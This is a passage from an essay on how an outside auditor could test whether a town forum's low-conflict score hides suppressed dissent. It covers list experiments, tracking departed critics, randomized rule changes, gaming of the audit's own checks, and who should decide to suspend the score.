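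It isn't always obvious which questions people will answer dishonestly. After Kenya's 2007 election, a survey of 1,927 people asked about vote buying both directly and with lists. The two methods gave about the same share of people who had received money, but the list suggested that more people had let the money influence their vote than admitted it directly. Blair and colleagues suggest that people hide an answer when they have in mind somebody who might learn it, prefers a different answer and could punish them for giving the wrong one. An east-side resident may have the council in mind, so having an outside body run the survey could help more than a cleverer question.

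A list experiment can also miss lying if groups lie in opposite directions. Suppose east-side residents conceal their opposition from the council, while an equal number of west-side residents conceal their support for the police from critical neighbors. The errors cancel out, so the direct question and the list give the same total. The auditor would need separate estimates for each side of town, which requires many more people. With 2,000 people, the auditor can reliably detect a difference in opinion between two groups only if it exceeds about 20 points.

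Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement on only one, roughly halves the variance. In the example, that reduces the margin of error from 18 points to about 13. A single town would still do better with a trustworthy anonymous survey. The company could combine the members of all 200 forums in one list experiment.

### Following dissenters

The auditor can use old posts to find members who criticized the policy a year ago and others who defended it, then compare what happened to the two groups. Suppose there were 100 in each. If 55 critics and 85 defenders still post on any topic, and 30 critics and 10 defenders have closed their accounts, the forum has lost critics three times as fast as defenders.

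The auditor needs the defenders for comparison, because people who were unusually active in one month tend to post less later whatever their opinions. The auditor should also interview some of those who left, since a few may have just moved away. Critics may also leave because they lost the argument, not because anyone mistreated them. But if the council never answered them, the audit should report that.

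This check misses people who went quiet before the year began. If the most frightened members left two years ago, the remaining critics may be unusually tough, and their departure rate can look normal. The auditor should go back as far as the records allow. The auditor should also follow members who only saw a moderator remove a complaint, because Lee and her coauthors found that witnesses can feel alienated too.

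The research creates a list of dissenters, which could do more harm than the silence itself. Only the auditor should hold this list. The auditor should publish totals only for groups large enough to keep their members anonymous, then delete the names.

### Comparing the forum with outside records

The auditor should first look for the town's disputes in police statistics, council minutes, local news and court cases, and then check whether they appear on the forum. An auditor who reads only the forum can't discover a subject that nobody dares to mention there.

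Suppose police make 200 stops a month throughout the year, but forum posts about stops fall from 100 a month to 10. Over the same period, parking fines stay at 400 a month and posts about parking stay at 80. That would be strange if members had merely lost interest in the forum, because posts about parking would probably have fallen too.

The residents may have moved the discussion to a private chat group, which could be better for them but means the forum no longer represents the town. They may also have adopted coded terms that a keyword search misses, so someone who knows the town should read a sample of posts. And officers may have become more polite while making the same number of stops, which would give people less to complain about. The auditor can check this by asking people who were stopped recently how it went.

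### Tracing complaints to changes

The next check is to sample perhaps 50 complaints and trace what happened after each one. The auditor should distinguish between fixing one person's problem and fixing its cause. Suppose the forum's filter wrongly removes posts that mention police stops. Twenty residents complain, and moderators restore all 20 posts. Every complaint is resolved, and every complainant may be satisfied, but the filter removes another 20 posts the next month. Eventually people get tired of complaining, and the number of complaints falls.

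If the moderators had changed the filter after the first 20 complaints, the number would also have fallen, but for a good reason. A low number of complaints is therefore more reassuring when the auditor can point to changes that earlier complaints led to. Edmondson's study suggests that a high number of complaints with many changes may be a better sign than a low number with no changes.

More changes aren't always better, because some complaints are mistaken and some ask the forum to silence somebody else. If the moderators acted on every demand to remove the mother's posts about her son, they would be suppressing dissent by responding to complaints. The auditor should record what each complaint asked for and who would lose if the forum agreed. Moderators should also get credit for refusing a request and explaining why.

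### Lifting a restriction for some members

The last check is an experiment, so it can provide stronger evidence than the others. Suppose a forum's moderators must approve every post about the police before it appears. The forum lifts this rule for a random group of members for three months and keeps it for the rest. Rules against threats and personal abuse still apply to everyone.

If 12% of the members exempt from the approval rule criticize the policy publicly and 4% of the others do, the rule was keeping about 8% of members from criticizing it publicly. Private opposition is 40%, so the gap between private and public dissent was 36 points with the rule in place, and the rule accounts for less than a quarter of it. The rest might come from fear of neighbors, indifference or a belief that posting is useless.

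If nothing changes after the rule is lifted, that is only weak evidence of agreement. People may not believe the change is real, or may expect the rule to return and moderators to remember what they wrote. Kuran's model suggests that the change may also reach too few people. If it encourages only one or two of the ten residents in the example, there may never be enough complaints for the others to join in, although the same change for all ten might lead everyone to complain. The company could avoid this by lifting the rule for everyone in 20 randomly chosen towns. A council with a single forum could lift it for everyone in randomly chosen months, though people may need longer than a month to trust the change.

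If dissent returns, the auditor should wait before measuring it, because the first weeks may bring a burst of old grievances and a few people who enjoy testing the limits. The auditor should care more about whether ordinary members are still disagreeing in the third month, and whether they mostly do so without abuse.

### When the checks become targets

These checks are proxies too. If the council rewarded the forum's staff for a high ratio of public to private dissent, they could open a monthly "complaints thread" and urge members to post mild criticism. They could also survey only active members, which would lower the count of private opponents. Either would improve the ratio without making it safer to criticize the police. Contributors to Community Notes seem to have changed which notes they rated after a reward rule took effect, though the cause is disputed. A forum's staff could adapt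 to an audit similarly.

Rotating the checks makes them harder to manipulate. Suppose the auditor has six checks and picks two at random after each quarter ends. If the staff have learned to manipulate three of the six, there is a 20% chance that they can manipulate both of the checks picked. The chance of this happening four quarters in a row is about 1 in 600. This assumes that the other three checks would clearly reveal the problem, which they may not. Changing the checks also interrupts trends, so the auditor should collect data for all six every quarter but show the staff only the two picked.

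Some measures should stay hidden from the people who run the forum, and no ranking software should use them. For example, the auditor might keep a few survey questions secret. The auditor should replace hidden measures after a few rounds, because if staff change the ranking every time they hear that a hidden result was bad, and keep the versions that pass, they are optimizing for that measure without seeing it.

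An outside auditor that wants the council to renew its contract may also avoid bad news. Hiring the auditor for a single fixed term and paying in advance reduces that pressure. The contract should also give the auditor the right to publish its results, because the council may find them awkward. When members who privately oppose a policy learn from a report that 40% of members do too, that can be enough, in Kuran's model, to start them talking. This is one of the main benefits of publishing the report, though some councils will see it as a reason to suppress the findings.

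These defenses work better if the staff are under less pressure to raise the main score. The council could aim for a range instead of the highest possible score. For example, it could try to keep hostile exchanges below ten a week and make no further changes to reduce them once it succeeds. It could also limit staff to a few ranking designs that people have reviewed, and leave the score out of pay decisions. A sudden, extreme improvement, such as the forum's fall from 40 hostile exchanges a week to almost none, should trigger an audit.

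If a forum stops trying to reduce hostile exchanges once they fall to ten a week, some people will face abuse that further work on the score might have prevented. The council can still help the people targeted and enforce the rules against those responsible, without making the total its goal.

### Who decides when to abandon a score

The auditor should report the evidence but shouldn't decide alone, since the decision also depends on what the town wants from its forum. The staff who built the score shouldn't decide either. The council has a conflict of interest when the silent members are its critics. A vote of current members isn't much better, because it excludes people who have already left, and the majority may be happier without them.

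The town could give the decision to a panel of residents. A lottery would fill some seats from everyone who had an account in the past two years, including former members. East-side residents and people who had filed complaints should each choose their own representatives for the other seats. The panel needs the power to suspend the score, because the council could ignore its advice.

The forum should also decide when to suspend the score before it sees any audit results. For example, it could do so if opponents' ratio of public to private dissent is less than half that of supporters in two audits in a row, and the comment-box experiment suggests that fear is the reason. If the auditor finds that staff removed complaints to improve the score, one audit should be enough to suspend it. During a suspension, the forum would have to stop ranking posts by the score, rewarding staff for it or quoting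 it in public. The auditor could keep recording it privately, since it may still help describe the forum even after it has failed as a target.

The council should have to show with evidence that the forum is harmonious. If only 10% of members answer the survey, nobody knows whether it is, and the council should stop claiming that it is until a better survey supports the claim. To restore a suspended score, the council would have to change whatever was keeping people quiet and pass a new audit.

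This arrangement works only where the operator accepts a limit on its power. A government that detains petitioners will not let a panel of petitioners overrule its statistics, and an audit there could expose participants. Outside researchers would have to rely on evidence that doesn't require anyone to identify themselves, and might reasonably decide not to survey at all.
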